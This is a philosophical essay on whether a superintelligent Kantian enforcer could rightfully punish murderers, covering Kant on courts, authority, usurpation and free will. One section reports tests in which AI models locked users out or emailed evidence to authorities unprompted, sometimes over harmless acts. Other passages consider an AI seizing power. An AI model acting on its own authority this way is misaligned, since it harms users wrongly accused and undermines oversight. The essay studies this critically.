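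The reply is correct about random answers. Three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement, and "forever" was one of eleven options, so someone choosing at random would satisfy both conditions about 4% of the time (3/7 × 1/11), well below 11%. But the reply does not account for people who habitually agree with survey statements, or who choose the most extreme option to show how much they dislike evil. The samples also came from online panels and did not represent the countries' populations. The survey is therefore decent evidence that some people hold these views, but weak evidence about how many, and weaker still about differences between countries.

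Even so, more than half of the 1,084 respondents said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. One percent is 82 million people, about seven times the middle estimate of the number of living murderers. Kant's rule, by contrast, does not allow endless pain for any of them, because no human being has inflicted endless pain on anyone. A strict enforcer would refuse an order to inflict it, whereas a merely obedient superintelligence might comply. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that giving such an order might one day be as easy as answering a survey question.

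### How language models punish now

Some recent studies examine what makes language models punish more or less, though they do not test whether the models are strict retributivists. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults as bystanders who could punish unfairness at some cost to themselves. The models relied on emotion, sometimes more than the people did, and were less sensitive to the cost. Asking a model to report its emotions made it punish more. The reasoning models in the study, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. All four models are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

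A strict enforcer would also ignore the downsides of punishing, but because of what the offender deserved. Kant says that nobody may punish out of hatred, and a sentence that rises with the judge's anger does not equal the crime. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested the influence of anger more directly by inducing it in models before they judged legal cases. With one steering method, anger tended to make models that reasoned before answering assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment. Without that reasoning, the effect was often weaker, and in some models it reversed.

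*LLMs on Trial* (2025) had models pass sentence in Chinese criminal cases and tested which details biased their sentences. Of 25 details about the substance of a case, it found that 17 biased the model Phi 4 and 9 biased Glm 4. To compare sentences of different kinds, the study counted life imprisonment as 400 months and immediate execution as 600. Kant would reject this conversion because he thinks life in prison, however long, has nothing in common with death. A machine trained with this conversion could learn to treat execution as the longest prison sentence.

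Models may also be somewhat cautious about desert. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the moral reasons that models and people chose. Frontier models picked "not deserved" slightly more often than "deserved" (46.0% against 44.0%), while human annotators picked "deserved" more often. This is weak evidence about criminal sentences, since people can deserve or fail to deserve many things besides punishment.

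Kant's island appears in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to keep AI systems aligned with a society's changing values. In one of its sample answers about punishment, even a community about to disband should first punish its last murderer. The paper scores that answer 2 for proportionality and 0 for care, equality, loyalty, authority and purity. Another answer, about innocent blood polluting the land, scores 2 for purity and 1 for proportionality, so the scoring separates two ideas that Kant presented together. But a negative retributivist could also score high for proportionality, so a designer who used that score alone could not tell whether a model would execute the last murderer or let him go.

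## Who has the authority to punish

So far the strict enforcer has lawfully held the office of judge. If it did not hold that office, it would have no right under Kant's theory to punish anyone, however guilty. The right to punish belongs to a ruler over his subjects (6:331), and only a court may apply it (6:332). If the superintelligence that found the pharmacy's ledger killed the baker on its own authority, a court that followed Kant would have to treat the killing as a crime.

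Kant disagrees with John Locke, who argued a century earlier that anyone may punish a breach of the moral law where no government exists. On Locke's view, a superintelligence that met a murderer in the wilderness would have the right to execute him.

### Rights without a judge

Kant asks us to imagine people without a state, as good-natured and law-abiding as we like (6:312). Each still has a right to do what seems right and good to him, without deferring to anyone else's opinion. Suppose a man takes a goat from his neighbour's field, believing that it strayed there from his own, and the neighbour sincerely calls this theft. Nobody has the standing to give a verdict that binds them both. Kant calls this condition devoid of justice, though not necessarily unjust.

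Varden (2010), in *Kant's Non-Absolutist Conception of Political Legitimacy*, separates two problems here. The assurance problem is that nobody can be sure others will respect his rights. The indeterminacy problem is that general principles of property and contract don't determine exactly who owns what.

A superintelligence might provide assurance by sheer power, but its intelligence alone would not remove the indeterminacy. Until somebody lays down a rule about strayed goats, there may be no answer for it to discover. Kant's rule of equality likewise leaves open the length of a thief's penal labour, so a private superintelligence that gave him three years would be imposing its own choice on him. Varden's *Kant's Four Political Conditions* calls such private limits on freedom "unilateral" and a public authority's limits "omnilateral", because a public authority chooses on behalf of everyone.

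This argument is weaker for murder. Poisoning a business partner is murder under any rule that people would be likely to adopt, and Kant has already fixed the penalty. The enforcer could say that a legislator or a court has nothing left to settle. Kant has to answer that being right about what someone deserves is different from having the authority to impose it. A passer-by with a perfect speed gun may know that a driver broke the limit, but the driver does not owe her a fine. If he did, he might also owe one to every other passer-by who measured his speed correctly.

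With only one superintelligence, that last worry disappears, but the driver would still be subject to the choice of a power that had appointed itself, and so would not be free in Kant's sense. This objection will not persuade someone who cares only whether the guilty get what they deserve. But Kant sets out the duty to punish in the same book as his definition of freedom, and an enforcer that accepts the duty on his authority can hardly ignore the definition.

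Anyone may prevent a crime without holding public office. In 1994 a machine could have knocked the poison out of the baker's hand, and Brecher and Hirsch (2025), in *Sanctions and Coercion*, read Kant's argument for coercion as being about this kind of physical resistance. Renzikowski, however, notes in *Kant on Punishment and Criminal Law* that in a constitutional state, protecting rights by force is primarily the state's task. Varden adds that injuring an attacker in self-defence does him no injustice but always involves a "formal" wrong, because it replaces a relation under law with violence. These arguments about resisting an attack do not justify the enforcer in punishing the baker, who has not attacked anybody for thirty years.

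Kant says that people who cannot avoid one another must leave the state of nature, and that each may force the others to do so (6:312). A superintelligence could claim that it and humanity are in a state of nature, and that it may therefore force everyone to accept its own court as the common one.

But the baker and her neighbours already have a common court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant holds that every rational being has a duty to enter a civil condition. If the superintelligence is a rational being in Kant's sense, it has this duty too, and the obvious way for a newcomer to fulfil it is to accept the existing court's jurisdiction. Kant says similarly in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that outsiders may not force states under a wider constitution, because states already have lawful constitutions of their own (8:355–356).

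### Why a people must judge itself

Kant divides the state's authority into three parts, which he compares to the steps of a syllogism (6:313). The legislator supplies the general law, the ruler commands people to act according to it, and the judge gives the verdict in the particular case. A government that also made the laws would be despotic. Neither the legislator nor the ruler may judge, though they may appoint judges. The people decide guilt through fellow citizens they have freely chosen for the purpose, as in a jury (6:317).

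Kant argues that an official who decides a subject's guilt may do him wrong, whereas a people that judges one of its own members is judging itself. Varden infers that if a jury makes a mistake, the people have wrongly judged themselves. As a claim about who suffers the injustice, the argument is poor, because an innocent man convicted by twelve strangers did not judge himself in any ordinary sense.

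The argument works better as a claim about reciprocity. A juror lives under the law she applies. She could be tried under it herself, and the man she convicts could later sit on her jury. This gives her a reason to ask what it would be like to face the same evidence and penalty. A superintelligence that no court could arrest, try or imprison would not have this relationship with the baker. Even if it were right far more often than any jury, its verdict would still come from outside the law it was enforcing.

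Kant does not let even a lawful sovereign take the juror's place. He says that acting as judge would be beneath the sovereign's dignity, because it would put him in a position to do wrong and expose him to an appeal (6:317). This objection would apply to a superintelligent enforcer even if it made no mistakes, since Kant bars the sovereign from judging because of his office and makes no exception for a sovereign who judges accurately.

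### No punishment between equals

For Kant, punishment requires someone who commands and someone who is subject to the command. States have no common superior, so he concludes that no war between them can be a war of punishment (6:347). An injured state may fight to defend its rights, but not to give the other side what it deserves.

Kant holds that a victor may not charge the defeated state for the cost of the war, since that would mean declaring the other side's war unjust and so turning the victor's own war into a punishment. For the same reason, the victor may not make the defeated country a colony or its people slaves (6:348).

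A superintelligence outside every state would be in much the same position. Suppose it asks a government to hand over a general who ordered a massacre, and the government refuses. Even if the general deserves to die, the superintelligence may not invade to punish him, or punish the government for sheltering him, because it is not the government's superior. If the general's troops attacked its data centres, it could perhaps defend itself as a state would, but it would have to stop once it was safe.

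Comparing a superintelligence to a state also gives human beings a claim against it. Kant says that in the state of nature one state may attack another merely because the other has become threateningly powerful, before it has done anything (6:346). This is one of his less attractive doctrines, and states have used it to excuse many wars. But if a superintelligence insists that it is in a state of nature with us, it has to accept that we may act against it because it is so powerful.

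### Vengeance and forgiveness

In the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant says that every violation of a person's right deserves punishment, but that the victim may not inflict it (6:460). Only a court may, acting under an authority over both parties. If we set civil law aside and consider people only under the laws of reason, nobody may avenge a wrong except God, the supreme moral lawgiver. From this Kant derives the duty to be forgiving. He says we must not even ask God for vengeance, partly because each of us is guilty enough to need pardon, and especially because nobody may punish out of hatred.

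Renzikowski warns against mixing the two kinds of penalty in this passage, since Kant's theory of criminal law deals only with punishment by a court. The distinction matters here because a superintelligence's knowledge might make it seem closer to God than to a magistrate. Kant reserves vengeance to God as *lawgiver*, and knowing what every murderer did, and perhaps something of why, would not make a superintelligence a lawgiver or give it the right to punish.

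Satne (2018) argues in *Forgiveness and Punishment in Kant's Moral System* that the duty to forgive is an imperfect one, which requires a forgiving character but not forgiveness every time. She thinks the duty applies when the wrongdoer repents. Kant warns against meekly tolerating wrongs, and on her reading we owe it to ourselves not to forgive the unrepentant. On this account, forgiving means giving up hatred and the wish that the wrongdoer suffer disproportionately. It does not mean giving up a right to punish, because private people never had one.

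One of Kant's reasons for this duty may not apply to an AI. Claudia Blöser, whose reading Satne discusses in *Kantian Guilt* (2021), derives the duty from human fallibility. We all do wrong, so we all need forgiveness. A machine that never did wrong would not need it. Kant's other reason would apply to exactly those machines capable of something like hatred.

A faultless and dispassionate superintelligence might therefore have no duty to forgive the baker. But it still could not punish the baker on its own authority, because it is not a court. The ban on private punishment comes earlier in the passage and does not depend on whether the punisher has faults or feels hatred.

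### An AI that has already taken power

All of this assumes that the superintelligence is a private party. If it had overthrown the government, it could cite Kant in its own favour. He says that once a revolution has succeeded and established a new constitution, subjects must obey whoever now has power, as good citizens, even though the revolution was unlawful (6:323). A superintelligence in control of the police and the army might say that it is now the ruler, that the baker is now its subject, and that it therefore has the right to punish that Kant describes at 6:331.

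The passage does not permit an AI to seize power. Kant calls any attempt to overthrow the sovereign high treason and thinks it may deserve death (6:320). A rule that sailors must obey whoever commands the ship after a mutiny doesn't permit anyone to mutiny. An enforcer that accepted Kant's doctrine beforehand could not plan a coup and count on 6:323 to make it lawful. Only an AI that came to accept Kant after taking power, or one that human rebels had put in charge, could use the argument.

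Scholars also disagree about which new rulers the passage covers. Varden thinks the duty to obey arises only if the new sovereign has a just institutional framework. She admits that many of Kant's formulations suggest the opposite, and the sentence at 6:323 contains no such condition. A few pages earlier, Kant says that people must obey the existing legislative power whatever its origin (6:319) and must put up with abuses even if they seem unbearable (6:320).

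Varden's case rests on Kant's account of the state in the *Anthropology*, where he combines freedom, law and *Gewalt* in four ways (7:330–331). (Translators usually render *Gewalt* as "force", but Varden argues for "violence".) Law and freedom without force make anarchy, law and force without freedom make despotism, and force alone is barbarism. Only a republic has all three, and Kant says that only a republic deserves to be called a true civil constitution. On Varden's reading, people under a despot may be prudent to obey but have no moral obligation to do so. Grgic makes a narrower exception in a doctoral thesis, arguing that there is strictly no right of rebellion but that people may resist a merely barbaric regime, because its monopoly of force has not created a condition of right.

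A superintelligence with a published criminal code and punctual trials would probably not be barbaric, but it would be a despot if it answered to nobody. Grgic's exception might then not apply, and readers would have to choose between Varden's reading, in which Kant denies that we owe such a ruler obedience, and the passage at 6:320, where Kant tells us to endure it. The literal text favours endurance, which is a good reason to think Kant was wrong about resistance. Varden's reading is perhaps best taken as what Kant should have said.

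### Could it represent the people's will?

An AI ruler need not be a despot, since Kant allows one person to represent the people's united will. According to Varden, a monarch who does so must govern by standing laws, not daily decrees. Those laws must restrict everyone's conduct in the same way, and the monarch must have no private interests that could distort them. The state must also relieve poverty and keep land and markets open to everyone.

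A superintelligence might meet most of these conditions better than any king has. It need not have relatives to favor, and it could apply the same rule to a million cases without tiring. The condition on property would be harder to meet. Kant says the supreme ruler may own nothing privately, because there would be no judge to settle a dispute between him and another owner (6:324). A superintelligence needs chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity. If it needed a river to cool its processors and a town needed the same river to irrigate its fields, it would be judge in its own case. To avoid this, it would have to hold its hardware as public property, under laws it could not rewrite for its own convenience.

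Kant's test for a just law requires only that a whole people could consent to it, so he cannot object to a particular law merely because nobody voted for it. A superintelligence could perhaps predict what a people could consent to better than the people themselves could.

Kant holds that every true republic is a representative system in which citizens protect their rights through their own deputies (6:341), and that a ruler who holds power in any other form must gradually change that form until it becomes a republic (6:340). A people also cannot give up its power permanently. Kant calls the right of supreme legislation the most personal of all rights, and says that whoever has it can control the people only through their collective will and can never control that will itself (6:342). So even if a superintelligence ruled rightfully for a while, it would have to use its power to make its rule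 unnecessary.

A superintelligence that seized the sovereign's office could not try the baker, because Kant holds that a sovereign may not judge. A jury of her neighbours, including some of her customers, would decide her case, and if they acquitted her, the enforcer could not punish her. Seizing the office would therefore not give the enforcer the authority to order 11 million executions on its own.

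Kant rejects the argument that monarchy is the best constitution if the monarch is good. He calls it a tautology, because it amounts to saying that the best constitution is the one that gives us the best ruler (6:339). The same reply would apply to defenders of a superintelligent enforcer, who might say that constitutional objections are pointless when the ruler is wise and kind.

### A kind master

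Sparrow has a fuller answer, taken from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people it affects, as those people judge them. Having this capacity is enough for domination, so an owner still dominates a dog that is allowed to run all over the house, and a dictator still dominates us even if he only ever interferes for our own good.

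Sparrow considers whether a superintelligence could act as an executive and not a legislature, listening to people deliberate and then carrying out what they decide. He replies that citizens are free under a government only if they can check it when its reasons fail to convince them, and that the last check is their ability to overthrow it. A superintelligence that could defeat any attempt to limit its power would listen to us only because it wanted to. He argues that even a guarantee that it would never *want* to harm us would not be enough, because it would still be able to if it did. It would have to be designed so that it could not harm us, and he doubts that this is possible. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

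The argument fits Kant's definition of freedom closely, but Kant could not accept everything it implies. He gives subjects no right to overthrow any sovereign, so by Sparrow's standard even the subjects of his ideal king are dominated. A defender of rule by a superintelligence could then ask why it is worse than rule by Frederick the Great.

Frederick needed his soldiers to march and his subjects to pay their taxes, whereas a superintelligence might not need people to obey it. Kant denied people the right to rebel but thought they could keep some hold over their rulers. He allows a "negative" resistance, in which the people's deputies refuse some of the government's demands, and says that if they never refused, it would be a sure sign of corruption (6:322). Refusal works only if the ruler needs what the deputies can withhold, so it would give people no hold over a superintelligence that ran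 its own power stations and police and needed no budget from parliament.

### An AI that a state appoints

An AI would not be usurping authority if a parliament made it a judge by law and human legislators could repeal that law. Kant says that the ruler appoints magistrates. The AI's authority would extend only to the state's own subjects. At the average rate implied by the middle estimate, a country with one percent of the world's people would have about 113,000 living murderers, and the AI would have no authority over the other 11 million or so worldwide.

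Within that country, the main obstacle is Kant's view that a people judges itself through *fellow citizens*. He gives citizens three attributes: freedom under laws they have consented to, equality, and independence (6:314). Equality means that citizens can bind anyone among the people who can bind them. Independence means not owing one's existence to another's choice. Kant used it to deny the vote to servants, apprentices and all women, which nobody should defend today. An AI would still have trouble with both equality and independence, because its existence depends on a company's choice if that company can switch it off, and the other citizens cannot bind it in practice if nobody can switch it off.

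Kant distinguishes the jury's finding of guilt from the court's application of the law. An AI might be allowed to apply the law, working out what sentence the statute requires after a jury has found the defendant guilty. It would have little to do in murder cases, because Kant leaves the court no choice of sentence, but a lot to do in theft cases, where the legislature would first have to settle the scale of penalties that Kant left open.

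Kant's reasons for protecting officials from dismissal do not apply to an appointed AI. He denies that a ruler may remove an official at will when the official has committed no crime (6:328), because competence takes years of preparation, during which the official could have trained for another living, and because posts would otherwise go to beginners. A new version of the software can be competent as soon as it is installed, and the old version gave up no other career to prepare for the post.

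Current law keeps the decision with people. The European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies as high-risk those systems that help judges research facts and apply the law, and its recitals say that the final decision must remain a human one. China's Supreme People's Court told courts in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases for them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a sentencing judge consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. These rules leave open how much a judge may rely on a machine whose reasoning she cannot follow. If she signed every sentence it proposed, she would still be the judge in law, but Kant would have reason to question whether she had made the decision.

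### Models that act on their own suspicions

Some AI models have acted against people they took to be wrongdoers without anyone asking them to, though none has yet claimed a right to punish. The best-known evidence is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the test report the company published with the model in May 2025. Testers put the model in situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line, and instructed it to do something like "take initiative". It frequently locked users out of computer systems or mass-emailed evidence of the wrongdoing to journalists and law enforcement. In one test, it worked for a drug company that was planning to falsify clinical trial results, and it wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration.

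Anthropic said that earlier models had also done this, though less readily, and warned that the model could act wrongly if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. These were staged tests with unusual instructions and more access to tools than normal, so they show what the model could be led to do, but not how often it did so in ordinary use.

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one model to stage scenarios that test another, and tried it on 14 leading models. Some of them tried to report organizations for supposed wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as putting clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggested that these models were guided more by familiar story patterns than by a consistent wish to reduce harm. An enforcer that behaved this way would punish people who had committed no crime.

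Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, tested models in a range of realistic misconduct scenarios and counted how often they told outsiders without their users' knowledge. The rates differed widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised them substantially, while harder tasks and more obvious alternatives to whistleblowing lowered them. The effect of the moral instruction is relevant to anyone thinking of making AI safe by making it more moral, because the instruction made models more likely to act on their own authority.

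From Kant's point of view, only some of these actions count as punishment. A model that writes to a regulator leaves the decision to a public authority, as a neighbour does by calling the police. Kant would object if the model lied or broke a contract to do so, but it would still not have punished anyone. A lockout that stops a user from deleting the only record of a dangerous side effect is like knocking poison out of someone's hand. If the model keeps the user locked out afterwards because he deserves it, it is punishing him. Mass emails to journalists can also punish, since they may ruin a person's name before any court has heard him, and an apology seldom repairs the damage.

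Developers have since written rules on whether their models may act as enforcers. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out publicly how the company's models should behave, forbids a model to adopt enforcing laws or morality as its own goal, such as through whistleblowing or vigilantism. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is more permissive about whistleblowing. It says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be acceptable once the model has tried everything else. For now, it asks Claude to largely rule this out because the model's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no established way to handle such reports.

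The first two reasons would weaken as models improved, and a superintelligence might say they had never applied to it. The third would not weaken, because people would still have to decide which of a model's reports to hear and who should hear them, however good its judgment became.

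## What counts as a crime and who can know that someone is guilty

A lawful court that took up the baker's case, with or without an AI's help, would have to establish that what she did in 1994 was a crime and that she is guilty of it. Kant is fairly clear about which acts are crimes, but in his lectures he set a very high standard for proving guilt. No court could meet that standard if he was right in his earlier work that nobody can know whether people are free.

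### Breaking a public law

Kant defines a crime as an intentional transgression, one that the person knows to be a transgression (6:224). Later he describes it as a breach of public law that makes someone unfit to be a citizen (6:331). Jacobsen (2024), in *Close encounter*, finds the later description hard to use because Kant does not say what makes a person unfit. Jacobsen also suggests that Kant leaves frauds the victim could have detected to the civil courts because buyers can protect themselves against them. Nobody can guard against theft in the same way, so theft makes everyone insecure. The text is so obscure here that the scholar Paul Natorp suspected the printer had lost part of the manuscript.

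On either definition, there is no crime without a law. A man who drinks away his savings or spends years wishing his brother dead may be vicious, but he has broken no public law. This limit matters more when the judge is a superintelligence, which might infer the wish from his diary and internet searches. In a law review article, Steffen derives a narrower definition from Kant's political theory, under which a crime must by its nature violate the political conditions of freedom, and the offender's maxim must be incompatible with Kant's principle of right. He concludes that a Kantian criminal code would be shorter than modern ones.

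The law must also have been public and in force when the person broke it. In *Should Criminals Be Punished for Their Folly?*, Moran and Timmermann infer that a new state may not punish wrongs that people committed in the state of nature. A superintelligence that founded a world state could not punish anyone for an act that was legal when they did it.

Murder was illegal in 1994, so the baker gains nothing from this rule unless it also covers the penalty. Moran and Timmermann think that every penal law must specify a sentence, which serves as a public threat. If the penalty for murder in her country was life imprisonment, an enforcer who executed her would be carrying out a threat that nobody had made. Kant does not discuss such a case. The enforcer could say that the legislators should have threatened death, but a judge who applies the law they should have passed is making law, and Kant gives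 that power to the legislature. More than half of the world's countries have abolished the death penalty, so this restriction would spare many of the 11.3 million murderers, though not those whose countries kept it.

### Could she have obeyed?

Whether the baker killed out of greed, jealousy or hatred is irrelevant to the court, just as people's reasons for obeying the law are irrelevant to the state. But according to Moran and Timmermann, the baker can deserve punishment only if she could have obeyed the law out of respect for it.

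Kant thinks people break the law because they expect to gain by it, never simply to defy it. The baker correctly expected the doctor to blame her partner's weak heart, so she may have made no mistake about her own interests. Nobody can act without an incentive, so if self-interest had been her only one, obeying the law would not have been a real option for her.

Moran and Timmermann test this on Kant's remark that even a nation of devils could set up a state (8:366). These devils are intelligent and entirely selfish. Their state could threaten them and carry out its threats, but a devil who broke the law would not deserve to suffer for it. The same point answers Hegel's complaint that justifying punishment by threats treats a man like a dog threatened with a stick. Unlike a dog, a human being can obey the law because it is right.

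Some people seem to have no moral feeling at all, and on this account they may be closer to devils than to the baker. Kant denies that any human being entirely lacks moral feeling (6:400), but he assumes this without proving it. If he is wrong, a strict enforcer would have no duty to punish some of the offenders who seem to deserve it most.

### Inner wickedness

Kant recommends the death penalty because it falls on every criminal in proportion to his "inner wickedness" (6:333), which is strange if motives are irrelevant. Brooks, in *Kant's Theory of Punishment*, takes this to mean that a court must judge the offender's will as well as his deed. Kant also says that it matters whether someone acted in agitation or after cool deliberation (6:228). Brooks argues that courts have to assume a guilty state of mind because they cannot be certain of another person's, and so they risk punishing innocent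 people. He adds that this assumption may be the best anyone can reasonably do.

Kant's example of the Scottish rebels can be read in a less troubling way, which need not require a court to judge anyone's inner character. The court gives every rebel the same sentence, and the scoundrel suffers more because he clings to life. His wickedness affects how much the penalty hurts, but the judge doesn't need to identify him to choose the penalty. It is doubtful, though, that scoundrels cling to life more than others do, as the case of the terrified nineteen-year-old showed.

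Two other texts count against judging offenders by their inner character. In the *Religion* (1793), Kant argues that a wrong act rests on a general policy of acting wrongly, which would apply in endlessly many situations, and that the guilt is therefore infinite. But he says that a human court considers only the individual crime (6:72). Vilhauer, in *Five Perspectives on Holding Wrongdoers Responsible in Kant*, connects this with a lecture in which Kant leaves other people's dispositions for God to judge (27:451). So even a superintelligence that was very good at judging character would have no right to lengthen a sentence because the offender's character was bad.

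### What no court can see

Imputing the poisoning to the baker means judging that she did it freely and is answerable for it. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (cited by page, with A for the first edition of 1781 and B for the second of 1787), Kant explains why this judgment is difficult. He argues that everything that happens in time, including people's thoughts and decisions, follows from earlier events according to natural laws.

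Kant's example is a malicious lie. We can trace it to the liar's bad upbringing, bad company and natural insensitivity to shame, and explain it as we would any other natural event. We still blame him, because we suppose that his reason could have made him act differently whatever his history (A554–555/B582–583). This supposition requires what Kant calls transcendental freedom, a power to start something without being determined by earlier events.

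To make room for this freedom, Kant distinguishes a person's empirical character from his intelligible character. The empirical character is what we observe, and natural causes explain it completely. The intelligible character would be its basis outside time, where natural laws do not apply. In the first *Critique*, Kant claims only that such freedom is compatible with natural causes, without claiming to know that anyone has it. In a footnote he concludes that the real merit and guilt of actions, even our own, remain "entirely hidden from us". He reasons that nobody can find out how much of an act is due to nature or to innocent faults of temperament, so nobody can judge it with complete justice (A551/B579).

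Kant could mean that people are free but that we can't tell how far a particular act came from their freedom. Vilhauer thinks the problem is more serious, because for all we know our judgments of guilt never have a basis. The phrase "how much" fits the milder reading, while the surrounding argument, which treats freedom only as a possibility, fits Vilhauer's. Even on the milder reading, a court that has to give each criminal exactly what he deserves could not tell whether the baker deserved all of her sentence or a tenth of it.

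### How sure a judge has to be

According to Johann Friedrich Vigilantius's notes on Kant's 1793–94 ethics lectures, anyone who imputes a crime must have "the utmost moral and logical certainty" that the accused was its author (27:566). Even the highest probability isn't enough, because the judge would be gambling with another person's rights.

"Moral certainty" had usually meant a probability high enough for everyday life. Descartes's example was a person who has never been to Rome but doesn't doubt that it is in Italy. Di Giulio (2024), in *Between Faith and Judgement*, shows that Kant came to use the phrase for a person's conscientious judgment that what she is about to do is not wrong. This use goes with the old rule that you should not do what you have doubts about. Kant applies the rule to an inquisitor who condemns a man to death for his beliefs, and asks whether the inquisitor was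 sure enough of his revealed doctrine to destroy a human being on that basis (6:186).

Di Giulio points out that this rule concerns whether an act is right, not whether some event happened. So it doesn't settle how sure a court must be that the baker bought the poison. But the rule does apply to passing sentence, which is an act. A judge who condemns her because she deserves to die has to be sure that she deserves it, and for Kant that depends on whether she was free. So we can ask the judge the same question Kant asked the inquisitor, but about her free will instead of revelation.

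In the same lecture notes, Kant calls it "absolutely necessary" that the accused acted with freedom (27:559), and Vilhauer concludes that the standard of certainty covers the deed, the motive and the freedom of the will. This makes it hard to defend the natural reply that Kant was talking only about the facts. On that reading, a court must be certain that she poisoned her partner and meant to kill him, but it may take her freedom for granted, as we all do when we accept a promise or an apology.

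The facts-only reply is more plausible as advice to courts, which cannot suspend all trials until philosophers agree about free will. If a man is likely to kill again, the facts may be enough to justify locking him up, because the reason is the danger he poses. But a strict retributivist would execute the baker even when this protects nobody. His only reason is that she deserves it, and she does not deserve it if she was not free, so the facts alone cannot justify the execution.

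### Whether Kant later proved that we are free

In the preface to the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant says that practical reason establishes transcendental freedom after all. He later shows how with the example of a man whose prince orders him to give false evidence. The man knows that he ought to refuse, infers that he can, and so learns that he is free (5:30). If this inference is sound and applies to everyone, the judge can also be certain that the baker is free.

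Vilhauer gives two reasons why this falls short of the standard in the lectures. First, Kant's own theory of knowledge in the first *Critique* limits us to knowing things as they appear in experience, but the new argument reaches a conclusion about what we are apart from experience. Second, we can explain how "ought" implies "can" without that conclusion. In the *Groundwork*, Kant had argued that anyone deciding what to do must regard himself as free (4:448). Regarding himself as free is enough to make sense of his duties while he deliberates, and it leaves open whether he really is free. A judge could therefore think of herself as free when choosing a sentence and still treat the crime as the product of the offender's history.

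The man is aware of his own duty when he concludes that he could refuse, but a judge has to reach the same conclusion about somebody else. Evidence that the baker hid the bottle can show that she knew it was wrong to poison people, but it doesn't show whether she could have stopped herself.

Kant's new confidence led him to an ugly conclusion about children who show such early and constant wickedness that people call them born villains. In the second *Critique* he admits that blaming them seems unfair at first. But because he now takes their freedom as certain, he concludes that their unchanging wickedness makes them deserve punishment all the more (5:99–100). In the 1781 footnote, he had counted inborn temperament among the things that make a just verdict impossible.

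In his later paper, Vilhauer accepts the proof of freedom for the sake of argument and asks whether it supports penalties equal to the crime. Kant says that the degree of imputation depends on the obstacles a person had to overcome (6:228), so someone who gives in to a very strong temptation is less to blame. Vilhauer reads Kant as making this allowance in private life but not in criminal courts, and finds no good reason for the difference. If we recognise that people's freedom is sometimes limited when we judge a rude neighbour, we can hardly claim to know that someone we are about to execute acted with full freedom. He proposes that a court must choose the milder response when it is reasonable and the harsher one would do serious extra harm.

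That principle is persuasive, but Vilhauer's further claim that nobody coerced by law can deserve anything is harder to accept. Kant says that a creditor's right to repayment means only that the law may force the debtor to pay, and doesn't rest on reminding him of his duty (6:232). Vilhauer infers that the law must view the people it coerces as if they had no obligations. A court could not then say that they had violated any, so there would be nothing to punish. Moran and Timmermann, by contrast, hold that the state must assume everyone is capable of respect for the law, even though it need not appeal to that respect. Kant's wording favours them, since in the same passage he bases right on everyone's consciousness of obligation and denies only that the law may use this consciousness as an incentive. The case against equal penalties therefore rests mainly on the burden of proof.

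### What better evidence could settle

A superintelligence could do much to settle the ordinary questions in the baker's trial. With enough records, it might establish that she bought the poison and put it in her partner's coffee. It might also establish that she knew what the poison would do, wanted him dead, and understood that killing him was against the law. Intentions, unlike freedom, leave traces in what people buy, write and conceal. Mistaken convictions usually come from errors about these matters, so better evidence would prevent many of them.

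A superintelligence could also learn what pressures the defendant was under, such as debts, threats or weeks without sleep. This would help a court that adjusted blame to the obstacles a person faced. But to know how hard it was for her to resist, the court would have to know how strong her will was, as well as the temptation. Her giving in wouldn't show whether she couldn't resist or chose not to.

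Evidence can neither prove nor disprove that the baker's will was free in Kant's sense, because evidence concerns what happens in time and Kant places transcendental freedom outside time. He says that if we knew all of a person's incentives and circumstances, we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse and still maintain that he was free (5:99). So if a superintelligence simulated the baker's life a million times and she poisoned her partner in every run, she might still have been free. If she poisoned him in only half the runs, that would not show she was free, since the difference might be due to chance or missing data.

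Doubt about freedom also differs from doubt about facts because it applies to every case at once. An enforcer that would execute about 1,100 innocent people by mistake can reduce that number by investigating each case further. But if it is only 90% confident that human beings have the freedom that desert requires, it has a 10% chance of being wrong about all 11.3 million murderers, and further investigation of the baker or anybody else won't reduce that chance.

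Many philosophers, called compatibilists, would say that Kant asks for the wrong kind of freedom. They think a person is free enough to deserve blame if she understood her reasons and could respond to them, even if earlier events determined what she did. A superintelligence could test for that fairly well. Kant called this kind of solution a "wretched subterfuge" (5:96), and Vilhauer thinks that adopting it just to rescue our verdicts would be bad faith. A designer who adopted compatibilism for better reasons would solve the problem of evidence, but the enforcer would then punish people on a theory of freedom that Kant rejected.

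### Penalties we would choose from both sides

If courts can't know that criminals were free, they need a reason for their penalties that doesn't depend on desert. Vilhauer looks for one in Kant's idea that a just law is one everyone could rationally consent to. Kant thinks it would be irrational to consent to a hereditary nobility, since most people would end up as commoners (8:297). Yet he doesn't let people reject harsh penalties because they might end up as criminals. Vilhauer suggests that the difference, for Kant, is that nobody chooses to be born a commoner, while anyone can avoid committing a crime. If we don't know that everyone can avoid committing crimes, criminals' rational consent should count too.

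Vilhauer borrows a device from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. In Vilhauer's version, the people choosing assume that they are as likely to be punished as to be protected by punishment. They would want above all to do without punishment, so they would spend heavily on schools, jobs, drug treatment and voluntary therapy. But they would not abolish punishment immediately, because unchecked crime could return everyone to the state of nature.

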